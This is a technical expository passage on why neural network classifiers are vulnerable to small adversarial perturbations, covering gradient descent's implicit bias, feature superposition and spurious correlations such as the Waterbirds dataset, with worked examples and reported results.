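A large network can usually fit its training examples with many different parameter settings. These networks agree on the training examples but may disagree on slightly altered copies of them. Their average loss is nearly the same, so which one training produces depends on where gradient descent starts and the steps it takes. Researchers use the term implicit bias for gradient descent's tendency to favor some of these solutions over others. They have mostly studied it as a benefit, because it may explain why networks with more parameters than training examples still do well on new data.

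The theory is most complete for two-layer ReLU networks. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network's score is a weighted sum of these outputs, and the sign of the score is the predicted class. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, multiplying all its parameters by the same number greater than 1 lowers the logistic loss without changing any prediction. The parameters therefore keep growing during training, and only their proportions affect the predictions.

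Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, build on earlier theorems about where those proportions end up. The theorems concern gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. If the flow reaches a small enough loss, the proportions approach those of a stationary point of

$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i f_\theta(x_i) \ge 1 \ \text{ for every training example } i.$$

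A stationary point meets the first-order conditions for a minimum but may not be the global minimum. Roughly, then, training favours networks that have small parameters and score at least 1 on every training example.

For a linear classifier $w^\top x$, this preference helps against an $\ell_2$ attacker. Every training example lies at least $1/\|w\|$ from the boundary, and this distance is large when the weights are small. In a two-layer network, $\|\theta\|$ combines the parameters of both layers, and a small $\|\theta\|$ does not guarantee a large distance.

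### Clusters that lie far apart

Frei and colleagues studied data with well-separated classes, made up of $k$ clusters in $d$ dimensions. All inputs in a cluster share a label, and each input is the cluster's centre $\mu_j$ plus random noise. The centres have length $\sqrt d$ and are nearly at right angles to each other. If the classes were cats and dogs, the clusters could be kinds of picture, such as sleeping cats, cats in profile and running dogs.

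They proved that, with high probability, every network that gradient flow can approach in this setting classifies new inputs accurately, given at least $k\ln^2 d$ training examples. But if each class has at least a fixed share of the clusters, a small change, of length of order $\sqrt{d/k}$, flips these networks' answers on almost every input. The change depends only on the cluster centres and the input's class, so the same change works on nearly every picture of a cat, and against all of these networks, however many hidden units they have.

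For the same data, Frei and colleagues constructed an accurate network that withstands changes of up to $\sqrt d/8$. When the clusters are tight, giving each input the label of its nearest training example is also accurate, and an attacker needs a change of order $\sqrt d$ to defeat it. So a classifier for these data doesn't have to be fragile. Gal Vardi, Gilad Yehudai and Ohad Shamir had proved a similar result in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022), but only for attacks on the training examples and with fewer examples than dimensions.

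### Adding before or after the threshold

*Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proves that when the centres are exactly orthogonal, every hidden unit that pushes the output towards "cat" ends up with weights close to a multiple of the average of all the cat centres. Every unit that pushes it towards "dog" does the same with the dog centres. Li, Pan and colleagues call this feature averaging, and Min and Vidal (2024) had conjectured it in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* The proof covers networks whose output weights stay fixed during training.

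Up to scale, the trained network then computes

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{j\in J_+}\mu_j^\top x\Big) - \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{j\in J_-}\mu_j^\top x\Big),$$

where $J_+$ and $J_-$ are the cat and dog clusters and $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. Suppose that each class has $k/2$ clusters, and take an input at the centre of a cat cluster, $x = \mu_i$. Because the centres are orthogonal, $\mu_i^\top\mu_i = d$ and all the other products are zero, so the cat sum is $d$ and the dog sum is 0. An attacker subtracts a small multiple $t$ of every cat centre and adds the same multiple of every dog centre:

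$$\delta = -t\sum_{j\in J_+}\mu_j + t\sum_{j\in J_-}\mu_j, \qquad \|\delta\| = t\sqrt{kd}.$$

The cat sum falls to $d - tkd/2$ and the dog sum rises to $tkd/2$. They are equal when $t = 1/k$, which gives

$$\|\delta\| = \frac{\sqrt{kd}}{k} = \sqrt{\frac{d}{k}}.$$

With $d = 10{,}000$ and $k = 100$, each centre has length 100. Subtracting 1% of each of the 50 cat centres lowers the cat sum from 10,000 to 5,000, and adding 1% of each of the 50 dog centres raises the dog sum from 0 to 5,000. The two sums are now equal, so a change slightly longer than this one, which has length 10, flips the answer. Yet any two centres are $\sqrt{2d}$, or about 141, apart, so a classifier that picked the nearest centre would withstand changes of length up to about 70. If the noise has variance 1 in every direction, as Li and colleagues assume, its length in a typical input is about 100. That is ten times the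 length of the attack, but the noise almost never causes an error.

A network with one hidden unit per cluster can be much more robust:

$$f_{\text{robust}}(x) = \sum_{j\in J_+}\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\mu_j^\top x - \frac d2\Big) - \sum_{j\in J_-}\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\mu_j^\top x - \frac d2\Big).$$

Adding 1% of every dog centre now raises each dog product from 0 to 100, below the threshold of 5,000, so every dog unit still outputs zero. A change of length 50 can reduce the cat unit's output to zero and leave the score at zero, but it takes a change of about 70 to make the network output "dog". Li and colleagues prove a lower figure of $\sqrt d/3$, or about 33, which allows for noise.

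Both networks use the same 100 patterns. A unit that detects one kind of cat is a weak feature, because it responds to only 1% of inputs and has a correlation of about 0.1 with the label, but silencing it takes a change of 50. Weak features are therefore not always fragile. The averaging network is fragile because it sums the patterns before applying a threshold, so 100 individually negligible changes add up. Separate units need the $d/2$ thresholds to be robust. Without them, an attacker could flip the answer by spreading a change of length about 14 over all 50 dog units.

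The preference for small parameters works against these thresholds. An averaging network that scores 1 at every cat centre and $-1$ at every dog centre can have $\tfrac12\|\theta\|^2$ as low as 0.14. The robust network above needs about 100, almost all of it from the thresholds. Training need not find the smallest possible parameters, so this comparison is only suggestive.

These numbers illustrate the geometry but don't meet the theorem's conditions. Li and colleagues assume that $d$ grows at least as fast as $k^{10}$, which for 100 clusters would mean roughly $10^{20}$ dimensions.

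### Why the hidden units don't specialise

Li and colleagues traced each step of gradient descent, starting from tiny random weights. Each cat picture that activates a "cat" unit adds a multiple of itself to the unit's weights, and the multiple is larger when the network does worse on that picture. At the start, the network does about equally badly on every picture, so all the cat clusters add similar amounts to the unit's weights. After one step, every cat picture in the training set activates every "cat" unit, so all the clusters keep contributing. If the network does better on one cluster than on the others, that cluster contributes less until performance on the others catches up. Nothing in this process leads a unit to respond to only one cluster.

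In simulations with 10 clusters in 3,072 dimensions, increasing the training set from 1,000 to 50,000 examples didn't prevent averaging. But the averaging depended on small starting weights and a small learning rate, so gradient descent doesn't necessarily cause it.

Whether gradient descent finds the robust solution also depends on the units' activation function. Min and Vidal raised the output of each ReLU to a power, with a correction for the length of the unit's weights. A unit then responds much less to inputs that point in a different direction from its weights. Their experiments suggest that such units learn individual centres. The resulting classifier would withstand changes of up to about 0.71 times the length of a centre, compared with $1/\sqrt k$ times for feature averaging. In the worked example, these limits are about 71 and 10. *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers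 for Orthonormal GMMs* (Min and Vidal, 2025) later proved that, for clusters of this kind, standard training can find a robust classifier without adversarial examples.

### Labels for each cluster

More detailed labels can also make the network robust, without replacing its ReLU units. Suppose every training picture is labelled with its cluster, such as "sleeping cat", and the network learns to predict which of the $k$ clusters a picture belongs to. It then answers "cat" or "dog" by adding up the probabilities of the clusters in each class. Li and colleagues proved that, with this training, each hidden unit learns the centre of a single cluster, and the classifier withstands changes of order $\sqrt d$. Cluster labels help because confusing sleeping cats with cats in profile raises the loss, whereas a unit can respond to both without raising the loss when the only labels are "cat" and "dog".

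Cluster labels don't rule out a fragile solution, though. Li and colleagues construct a $k$-class network that adds the sum of all the cat centres to the weights of every cat unit. It classifies clean inputs almost perfectly, but changing inputs by an amount of order $\sqrt{d/k}$ can still make it misclassify them. Training on cluster labels works because gradient descent doesn't converge to this network, so its implicit bias here leads to a robust solution.

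They tested the idea on real images by training ResNet-18 networks to tell odd from even digits in MNIST, and the first five classes of CIFAR-10 from the other five. They trained some networks on only these two labels and others on the usual ten, then merged the ten outputs into two. The networks trained on ten labels were more accurate under PGD attacks on both datasets, with $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ budgets.

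In a further test on CIFAR-10, they replaced the last layer of a trained ResNet-18 with a small two-layer network and compared its weights with the average internal features of each class. The weights aligned about equally with all five classes under a label when the network was trained on two labels, but mainly with one class each when it was trained on all ten. This fits the theory, but they first averaged the weights over groups of three units, which may make the units look more mixed than they are.

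Ten class labels are not enough to make a network robust on photographs. Ilyas and colleagues trained standard networks on CIFAR-10 with all ten of its labels, and the networks were still fragile. A class such as "cat" may contain many clusters, and nobody has a list of them. Labels for the parts of objects may be a practical substitute for cluster labels. Li and colleagues cite work by Chawin Sitawarin and colleagues in which part labels improved robustness. Adversarial training needs no extra labels, and in the simulations it partly separated the clusters and made the network almost as robust as cluster labels did.

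### A preference for simple features

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, studied networks that ignore useful features altogether. Simplicity bias is the tendency of standard training to find simple models. They measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a boundary needs to get the best accuracy from it. In one of their artificial datasets, each input is a list of numbers, and any one of them is enough to predict the label perfectly. The first number needs a boundary with only one piece, a single cut-off between the classes, while each of the others needs four pieces because the classes alternate in five stripes.

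The trained networks used only the first number, even when there were 249 striped numbers. Shuffling all the striped numbers among the examples left the networks' predictions essentially unchanged, while shuffling the first number reduced their accuracy to chance. An $\ell_2$ attacker would need a change of order $\sqrt d$ to fool a classifier that used all $d$ numbers, but a change that didn't grow with $d$ was enough to fool the trained networks. Shah and colleagues also proved, for a simpler dataset with one linear and one striped number, that a network with one hidden layer learns to rely almost entirely on the linear one.

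The same behaviour appeared with pictures of a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck. Networks with four standard architectures learned only the digits, although a network trained on the vehicles alone reached 95.4% accuracy.

This bias can also reduce clean accuracy. In another dataset, the simple number predicted the label only 95% of the time, while numbers with seven stripes predicted it perfectly. The networks still relied on the simple number and got about 95% of test examples right. Without the simple number, the same networks learned the stripes and reached 100%.

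This complicates the claim that training on average loss favours any pattern that helps prediction, because gradient descent may fail to learn a feature that would lower the loss. Using the stripes would have lowered the expected loss, but the networks had already fitted between 98.4% and 99.9% of the training examples without them, presumably by memorising the exceptions. That left little training error to push the networks towards the stripes.

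By this measure, a weighted sum of 3,072 pixel values is as simple as a feature can be, even if the weights look like noise to a person. The shape of a cat, by contrast, is complex. Simplicity bias could therefore help explain why networks pick up patterns that people can't see. However, Shah and colleagues designed their data to contain a sharp contrast between simple and complex features, and photographs may not have one. Li and colleagues also regard feature averaging as a kind of simplicity bias, because the averaging network uses every cluster but combines them in a nearly linear way.

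Two common remedies, combining several independently trained networks and adversarial training, failed to make classifiers use the complex features in these datasets. Adversarial training did make networks somewhat more robust when there were several simple features to combine. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) has since given a more general definition of the bias and established it for networks with one hidden layer.

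### Other optimisers and larger networks

The choice of optimiser can change which features a network learns. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compares gradient descent with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size separately for each parameter. On an artificial dataset of clusters, gradient descent learned a linear decision boundary that passed closer to the data than necessary, while Adam learned a nonlinear boundary nearer to the best possible one.

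Learning more features isn't always an advantage. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares Muon, a newer optimiser that learns features more evenly, with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual form of gradient descent, which uses a few examples at a time. The networks were trained on pictures of handwritten digits with an added pixel that indicated the label in the training data but was misleading elsewhere. SGD did better when the pixel was faint, because it concentrated on the digit. When the pixel was bright, SGD concentrated on the pixel, and Muon did better because it learned the digit as well.

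Even when implicit bias favours the most robust boundary, gradient descent may approach it slowly. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, analysed a network with two hidden units and two training points, at $-1$ and $1$. The most robust boundary is at 0. After $t$ steps, the trained boundary lies at a distance of roughly

$$\frac{c}{\ln t},$$

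where $c$ depends on the starting weights. In over 10% of successful runs, $c$ was at least 1. With $c = 1$ and a learning rate of 0.05, the boundary would need more than $10^{40}$ steps to come within 0.01 of the best position. But it would come within 0.1 after about 100,000 steps, so the slow convergence costs little robustness in this example. Smorodinsky and colleagues expect larger networks to have the same problem, but their proof doesn't cover them.

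None of the proofs about clusters covers networks with many layers, and they all assume that the cluster centres are orthogonal or nearly so. The experiments on real pictures used small images and a network of moderate size. Nobody has proved, either, that a network for photographs could be much more robust than today's standard ones without losing accuracy. People recognise animals despite changes that fool a network, which suggests that such a classifier is possible, but this isn't evidence that gradient descent could find one in a network of practical size.

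## How overlapping internal features let small changes accumulate

In the artificial problem of Tsipras and colleagues, the 10,000 weak features are separate numbers in the input, and the classifier only has to add them up. A deep network also has to pass the features it finds in a picture from layer to layer as a list of numbers, and there are often more features than numbers in the list. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, which has to tell 1,000 classes apart using 512 numbers. When features share numbers like this, small changes to many features can add up to a large change in one.

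### Why sharing dimensions is cheap on average

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes how a network can store more features than it has dimensions. The $m$ numbers that a layer puts out are a point $h$ in $m$-dimensional space. The network represents each feature $i$ as a direction $v_i$ of length 1, and

$$h = \sum_i a_i v_i,$$

where $a_i$ is the strength of the feature in the current picture. Only $m$ directions fit at right angles to each other, so a network that stores more features must let some directions overlap. This is superposition. A later layer that reads feature $j$ by measuring $h$ along $v_j$ gets

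$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i\neq j} a_i\,(v_j^\top v_i).$$

The first term is the feature itself. The sum is interference from the other active features, each contributing in proportion to its overlap with $v_j$. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews lower bounds on this overlap. If 100 directions share 20 dimensions, at least one pair must overlap by 0.2 or more.

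Interference does little harm on average if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most pictures. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, in which two features with strengths $a_1$ and $a_2$ share one dimension. The layer stores $h = a_1 - a_2$, and the next layer treats a positive value as the first feature and a negative value as the second. This fails only when both features are present, because they cancel and the next layer detects neither. If each feature is present independently with probability $p$, and at strength 1, the expected squared error is $2p^2$. Giving the dimension to one feature and always reporting the other as absent has an expected error of $p$. At $p = 0.01$, these errors are 0.0002 and 0.01, so sharing makes the error fifty times smaller.

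A collision adds to the average loss only when it occurs, so sharing lowers that loss whenever $p$ is below one half. But an attacker who can add the second feature to a picture containing the first can cause a collision every time, and the next layer then misses both features.

### Two hundred small shifts

Suppose a network reads a feature for "ship" as 1 when a ship is present and 0 otherwise, and 200 other features have directions that each overlap the ship direction by 0.1. An attacker raises each of the 200 by 0.05, a twentieth of its full strength. The ship reading moves by

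$$200 \times 0.1 \times 0.05 = 1.0,$$

so the network now reads a ship where there is none.

Ordinary pictures almost never do this. If each of the 200 features is present in 1% of pictures, independently and at full strength, a picture contains two of them on average, which adds 0.2 to the reading. Interference of 1.0 or more requires at least ten at once, which happens in about one picture in 25,000. The chance that all 200 are active together is $10^{-400}$. A network can also learn to subtract a constant from each reading and treat anything below zero as absent. This removes the usual small interference, but not the large interference produced when many features are activated together. Real features are not independent, and training can arrange their directions so that common combinations interfere less. Uncommon combinations can still interfere strongly, because preventing this would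 barely lower the average loss on the training data.

The attacker's advantage depends on how we measure the change. If the limit applies to each feature separately, the 200 overlapping features together move the reading twenty times as far as the ship feature could alone. If the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the whole change, the best attack moves the reading by $\sqrt{1 + 200\times 0.1^2} \approx 1.73$ per unit of length, compared with 1 when no features overlap. For $d$ features with directions spread as evenly as possible in $m$ dimensions, that factor is $\sqrt{d/m}$. In practice the attacker changes pixels, so the size of the change needed to shift a feature also depends on the earlier layers.

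The small effects add up here as they do in the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues. Each of the weak features described by Tsipras and colleagues is slight evidence for the class, whereas the 200 features here may have nothing to do with ships. These features affect the ship reading only because of how the network stores them.

### Toy models with 100 features in 20 dimensions

*Toy Models of Superposition* tested the connection in small networks that compress a list of features and then reconstruct it. Vulnerability to attack more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, extended the test with a stronger attack. Their networks compress 100 features into 20 numbers and rebuild them:

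$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

They trained 30 such networks, varying the probability that a feature is present from 100% down to 10%. Networks store more features when each one is rarer, so changing this probability controls the amount of superposition. The attacker could change the input by up to a tenth of its average length and tried to make the reconstruction as bad as possible. Networks with more features per dimension were more vulnerable, except for a dip in vulnerability where features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions, as in the two-feature example.

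Gorton and Lewis then reversed the experiment by training the networks on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs. The resulting networks were less vulnerable and stored fewer features per dimension. In one pair they compared in detail, the standard network had about twice as much interference between features as the robust one. Some robust networks withstood attacks better than their number of features per dimension would predict, so the arrangement of the feature directions seems to matter as well as their number.

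Changing how often features occur also changes the inputs on which the attack is measured, which could confound the first result. Gorton and Lewis argue that rarer features should, if anything, make a network look safer. The adversarially trained networks also help address this concern, because they differ in superposition while the data stay the same, and they follow the same trend. Gorton and Lewis offer the intuition, without deriving it, that standard training keeps interference low on average, while adversarial training keeps it low in the worst case.

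### Measuring superposition in real networks

Nobody can count how many features share a dimension in a network trained on photographs, because nobody has a list of its features. Gorton and Lewis instead used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds a layer's output from a few of them at a time. They applied it to ResNet18 networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, one in the standard way and others adversarially with $\ell_2$ budgets of 1, 3 and 5. With the same number of directions allowed per input, the autoencoder rebuilt the outputs of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and say they can think of no other explanation. Another possible explanation is that robust networks ignore fine detail, which could make their outputs simpler to rebuild whether or not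 the remaining features overlap.

In the last stage of the network, the average number of active dictionary directions rose from 126 on clean pictures to 351 under the PGD attack. This is what we would expect if attacks work by switching on many interfering features, but a one-step attack raised the average only to 128. The increase under PGD might also occur because an autoencoder fitted to ordinary pictures needs more directions for any unusual input.

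Another way of counting gives a different answer. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, calculated each dictionary direction's share $p_i$ of the total activation and defined the effective number of features as

$$F = e^{-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i}.$$

$F$ is 100 when a hundred directions have equal shares and close to 1 when one direction dominates. If superposition causes vulnerability, adversarial training should lower $F$. On ten-class problems it lowered $F$ by up to 60% in some small networks, but on two-class problems it raised $F$ to as much as double. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half their effective features and the deepest layers gained up to four times as many. The gain disappeared when the network was a quarter as wide.

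Bereska and colleagues conclude that a network with spare capacity can become robust by adding features, while one without it has to drop some. ImageNet, with its thousand classes, is a hard task for a ResNet18, so this pattern might also explain the reduction that Gorton and Lewis inferred. But the two measurements aren't directly comparable, and $F$ depends on how the autoencoder was set up.

Shi and colleagues warn against treating such proxies as counts of overlapping features. Reconstruction error has untested confounds, and the entropy-based number reflects the autoencoder's dictionary as much as the network. They also cite work in which autoencoders scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several standard tests, even though their directions had barely moved from their random starting points. They think controlled examples link shared directions to vulnerability, but that it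 is still unclear how common this is in ordinary deep networks.

### The most damaging change

Stevinson and colleagues avoided the need to discover features by treating the classes themselves as features. In their artificial task, each input number is evidence for one of $k$ classes, and the correct label is the class with the largest total. The network compresses the input into $m$ numbers, $h = W_e x$, and computes the score of class $c$ as $w_c^\top h$. To turn class $s$ into class $t$ with the smallest $\ell_2$ change, an attacker should use

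$$\delta \;\propto\; W_e^\top (w_t - w_s).$$

In the trained networks, the direction that stores the evidence for a class is close to the direction that reads it. The attack given by the formula therefore changes the evidence for every class in proportion to how much that class's direction overlaps with $w_t - w_s$, including classes that are neither the source nor the target.

They compared this prediction with the changes that PGD found, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 with 30 classes in 10 dimensions, and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions. High similarity is expected here because the network is linear, which makes the formula the gradient of the difference between two scores, and PGD follows gradients. PGD would find nearly the same direction whether or not the classes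 overlapped.

Removing the overlap is a better test. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned directions at right angles, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example. An attacker could still change the network's answer, but only by making another class's evidence really the largest. With fewer dimensions per class, accuracy under attack fell steeply:

| Size of the compressed layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
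|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

With one class per dimension, accuracy is below 100% even without overlap, perhaps because errors on unaltered inputs and real changes of class also count against robust accuracy. Each step along a row also adds classes, which makes the task harder. That can't fully explain the lower robustness, because 10 classes in 5 dimensions are far more robust than 6 classes in 2.

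### Why attacks transfer between networks

An attack that exploits overlap should fool another network only if that network's directions overlap in the same way. Stevinson and colleagues give an example with three classes in a plane. In both networks, class 1 has the direction $(1, 0)$ and class 2 has $(0, 1)$. Class 3 points along $(1, 1)/\sqrt2$ in network A and along $(1, -1)/\sqrt2$ in network B.

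To turn class 1 into class 2, the best attack on network A lowers the evidence for class 1, raises the evidence for class 2 by the same amount and leaves class 3 unchanged. The best attack on network B changes the evidence for the three classes by $-1$, $+1$ and $-\sqrt2$ respectively, so class 3 changes most even though the attack does not target it. Per unit of length, this second attack moves the difference between the scores for classes 1 and 2 by 2 in network B but only by 1 in network A. Both networks have the same classes and the same number of dimensions, and the attack is half as effective on network A because one direction differs. Rotating all the directions together would make no difference, since it leaves every overlap unchanged.

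Stevinson and colleagues varied which kinds of evidence tend to occur together, and found that this affected how similarly separately trained networks arranged their features. When the evidence for each class occurred independently, networks trained from different random starting points settled on different arrangements, and only 5% of attacks transferred between them. When classes occurred in pairs, 33% transferred. When the classes formed a ring and neighbours tended to occur together, the networks settled on nearly the same arrangement and 98% of attacks transferred.

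Ilyas and colleagues argue that attacks transfer because different networks learn the same fragile features from the same data. In this task, all the networks learned the same features, yet attacks hardly transferred when the arrangements differed, so shared features are not always enough for transfer. The data remain central because their correlations determine how similar the arrangements become.

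### Vision transformers with and without a bottleneck

To see whether overlap also shapes attacks on photographs, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, which process a picture as a series of small patches. They inserted a bottleneck, a layer of only a few numbers, just before the class scores. For each successful attack, they measured two things for every class except the source and target. The first was how much the pixel changes push that class's score, and the second was how much the class's direction overlaps with $w_t - w_s$. If overlap determines the form of the attack, the two measurements should correlate across classes.

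In one example, the change that turned a truck into a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". On CIFAR-10, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 2/255, the averages were:

| Width of the bottleneck | Average overlap between classes | Correlation of the two lists | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
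| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The correlation follows the overlap closely, and the same trend appeared on three other image datasets and in two other architectures. But the correlation describes how an attack passes through the last layer. Each score measures $h$ along a class direction, so any attack that moves $h$ from the source towards the target must change the other scores according to their overlaps.

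The last column is more relevant to what causes the fragility, and it hardly changes. Widening the bottleneck from 2 to 10 cut the average overlap to a fifth but raised robust accuracy by only 2.3 points. As a share of clean accuracy, robust accuracy fell from 20% to about 15%. Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to argue that the networks aren't fragile merely because a tight bottleneck makes them less capable. The figures also suggest that overlap between classes in the last layer is not the main cause. Earlier layers might still contain overlapping features that an attack can use, but the experiment did not measure them.

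Overlap can also arise without a bottleneck. Weight decay, a standard penalty that keeps a network's parameters small, tends to make a layer's output use fewer dimensions than are available. As Stevinson and colleagues increased weight decay, the number of dimensions that accounted for 95% of the variation fell from 29 of 384 to 6, and the correlation between the two lists rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They suggest that ordinary regularisation, such as weight decay, may create vulnerability by accident. That is plausible, but the correlation measures the form of the attacks, not how easily they succeed.

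### Which features adversarial training drops

Gorton and Lewis found that adversarial training reduces superposition in toy models, but did not establish why. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) proposes that adversarial training makes a network give up its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to fit into the same space. Elimadi used the same kind of toy network, with 100 features in 20 dimensions. To set in advance which features would be fragile, Elimadi multiplied 70 of them by 0.2, so that a small change could easily overwhelm them, and the other 30 by 6.

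The adversarially trained networks dropped exactly those seventy features at all four levels of sparsity tested. At the two sparsest levels, standard training dropped none. This fits the proposal well, but the set-up makes the outcome hard to avoid. When each feature is present 10% of the time, the attacker's budget is roughly 0.9, while a fragile feature has a strength of about 0.19 when present. Losing a robust feature also adds 900 times as much squared error as losing a fragile one. The network only reconstructs its input, so "non-robust" here means faint, whereas the non-robust features Ilyas and colleagues describe are predictive of a label. Elimadi acknowledges that the analogy with classification is approximate. Bereska and colleagues also found that robust networks don't always end up with fewer features.

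### A mechanism or a rival explanation

Elimadi combines the two explanations by proposing that the data contain many faint predictive patterns, that keeping them lowers a network's average loss, and that superposition gives the network room to store them. Stevinson and colleagues add that a feature's robustness depends partly on how the network stores it. The same feature could be robust in one network but fragile in another where its direction overlaps with the directions that determine the class.

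Either kind of fragility can occur without the other, however. The most accurate classifier in the problem of Tsipras and colleagues uses each input separately and stores nothing in superposition, yet a small shift defeats it. The compressed networks in the task of Stevinson and colleagues are fragile even though every input is real evidence for its class, and a network with enough dimensions solves the same task with almost no fragility. In Nakkiran's terms, the compressed networks' fragility is a bug. Attacks that exploit it still transfer to 98% of other networks' answers under the right correlations, so transfer is weaker evidence than it seemed that an attack uses a predictive pattern. Crawford and colleagues treat transfer as evidence of a predictive pattern when they estimate how many attacks are bugs.

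Superposition alone also does not easily explain the relabelling experiments of Ilyas and colleagues. If attacks only raised unrelated features that happen to overlap with the target class, the new networks would not have learned to recognise ordinary pictures of that class. Gorton and Lewis suggest that attacks combine useful features that interfere with each other, but they didn't test this. Their suggestion is consistent with the formula for the best attack, in which the attack raises the target's own evidence along with everything that overlaps with it.

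On this evidence, superposition explains part of how the data-based account works inside the network and is a further source of bugs, but it doesn't replace that account. Gorton and Lewis suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. To test this, researchers would need to reduce the overlap throughout a real network, keep its data and task the same, and then attack it. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) reduces interference between features in language models to make it easier to change one feature without affecting others, but leaves open whether this also makes the models harder to attack.

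## What happens when a useful pattern stops holding

An adversarial example exists only because somebody changed an input. A classifier can also fail on unaltered inputs, when a pattern that predicted the label in the training data no longer predicts it where people use the classifier. Researchers call such a pattern a spurious feature. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) defines the term by splitting the input into two parts, $x = (x^c, x^s)$, such that

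$$P_{\text{train}}(x^c \mid y) = P_{\text{test}}(x^c \mid y), \qquad P_{\text{train}}(x^s \mid y) \neq P_{\text{test}}(x^s \mid y).$$

Among pictures with the same label, the core part $x^c$ looks alike in training and in use, while the spurious part $x^s$ does not.

A feature can be spurious without being fragile. If most cats in a collection of photos sat under warm lamps, the warm tint is a robust feature, but it doesn't help identify cats photographed in daylight. A faint fur texture may be fragile but not spurious, since it predicts cats everywhere until an attacker alters the picture. Ilyas and colleagues isolated fragile patterns in CIFAR-10 that still worked on the newer CIFAR-10.1, so those patterns were not spurious for that change of data. Some features are both fragile and spurious, such as a faint noise pattern from one camera.

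ERM does not distinguish among these features, because the training data include neither the attacker's changes nor the pictures the classifier will be used on elsewhere. Spurious features can also be easy to see.

### A background that is right 95% of the time

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built the Waterbirds dataset by combining photographs of birds with new backgrounds (*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, 2019). Most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land. Of the 4,795 training images, 184 show landbirds on water and 56 show waterbirds on land, according to *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026). Together they make up 5% of the training set.

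A classifier that uses only the background is right on 95% of the images and wrong on all the exceptions. Suppose the only other cue is the bird's shape, which indicates the right class 90% of the time, whatever the background. The background alone is then right on 9.5% of the images and the shape alone on 4.5%, so the most accurate classifier follows the background whenever the two disagree. If half the birds later appear in unusual places, that classifier's accuracy drops to 50%, while one that used only the shape would still be right 90% of the time.

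The average hides this failure, so Sagawa and colleagues divided the images into four groups, one for each combination of bird and background, and defined the worst-group risk as

$$\max_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big],$$

where $P_g$ is the distribution of group $g$. Their training method, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), minimises this maximum on the training data. It keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with high loss, and multiplies each example's gradient by its group's weight.

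They compared ERM with group DRO on a ResNet-50, in three training regimes. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever group does worst:

| Training on Waterbirds | ERM, average | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Until the network fits every training image | 97.3% | 60.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| With a strong penalty on large parameters | 95.7% | 21.3% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
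| Stopped early | 93.8% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% |

A network that fits every training image has almost no loss in any group, so group DRO has little left to improve. On CelebA, a set of celebrity faces in which hair colour correlates with gender, ERM and group DRO both scored 41.1% on the worst group with such a fit. The penalty and early stopping prevent a perfect fit, so the network has to get some training images wrong, and under ERM these are mostly the exceptions to the pattern. With the strong penalty, ERM labelled only 35.7% of the worst training group correctly, compared with 97.5% for group DRO.

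Small groups also generalise worse, because a network can memorise a few dozen images. Adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of each group, where $n_g$ is its size and $C$ is a constant, makes training concentrate on the small ones. With the strong penalty, this raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. Showing the network every group equally often did nearly as well on Waterbirds, with 88.0% against 91.4% for the best group DRO model. But on MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another, equal sampling reached 64.8%, compared with 66.4% for ERM and 77.7% for group DRO.

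### Recognising the hospital

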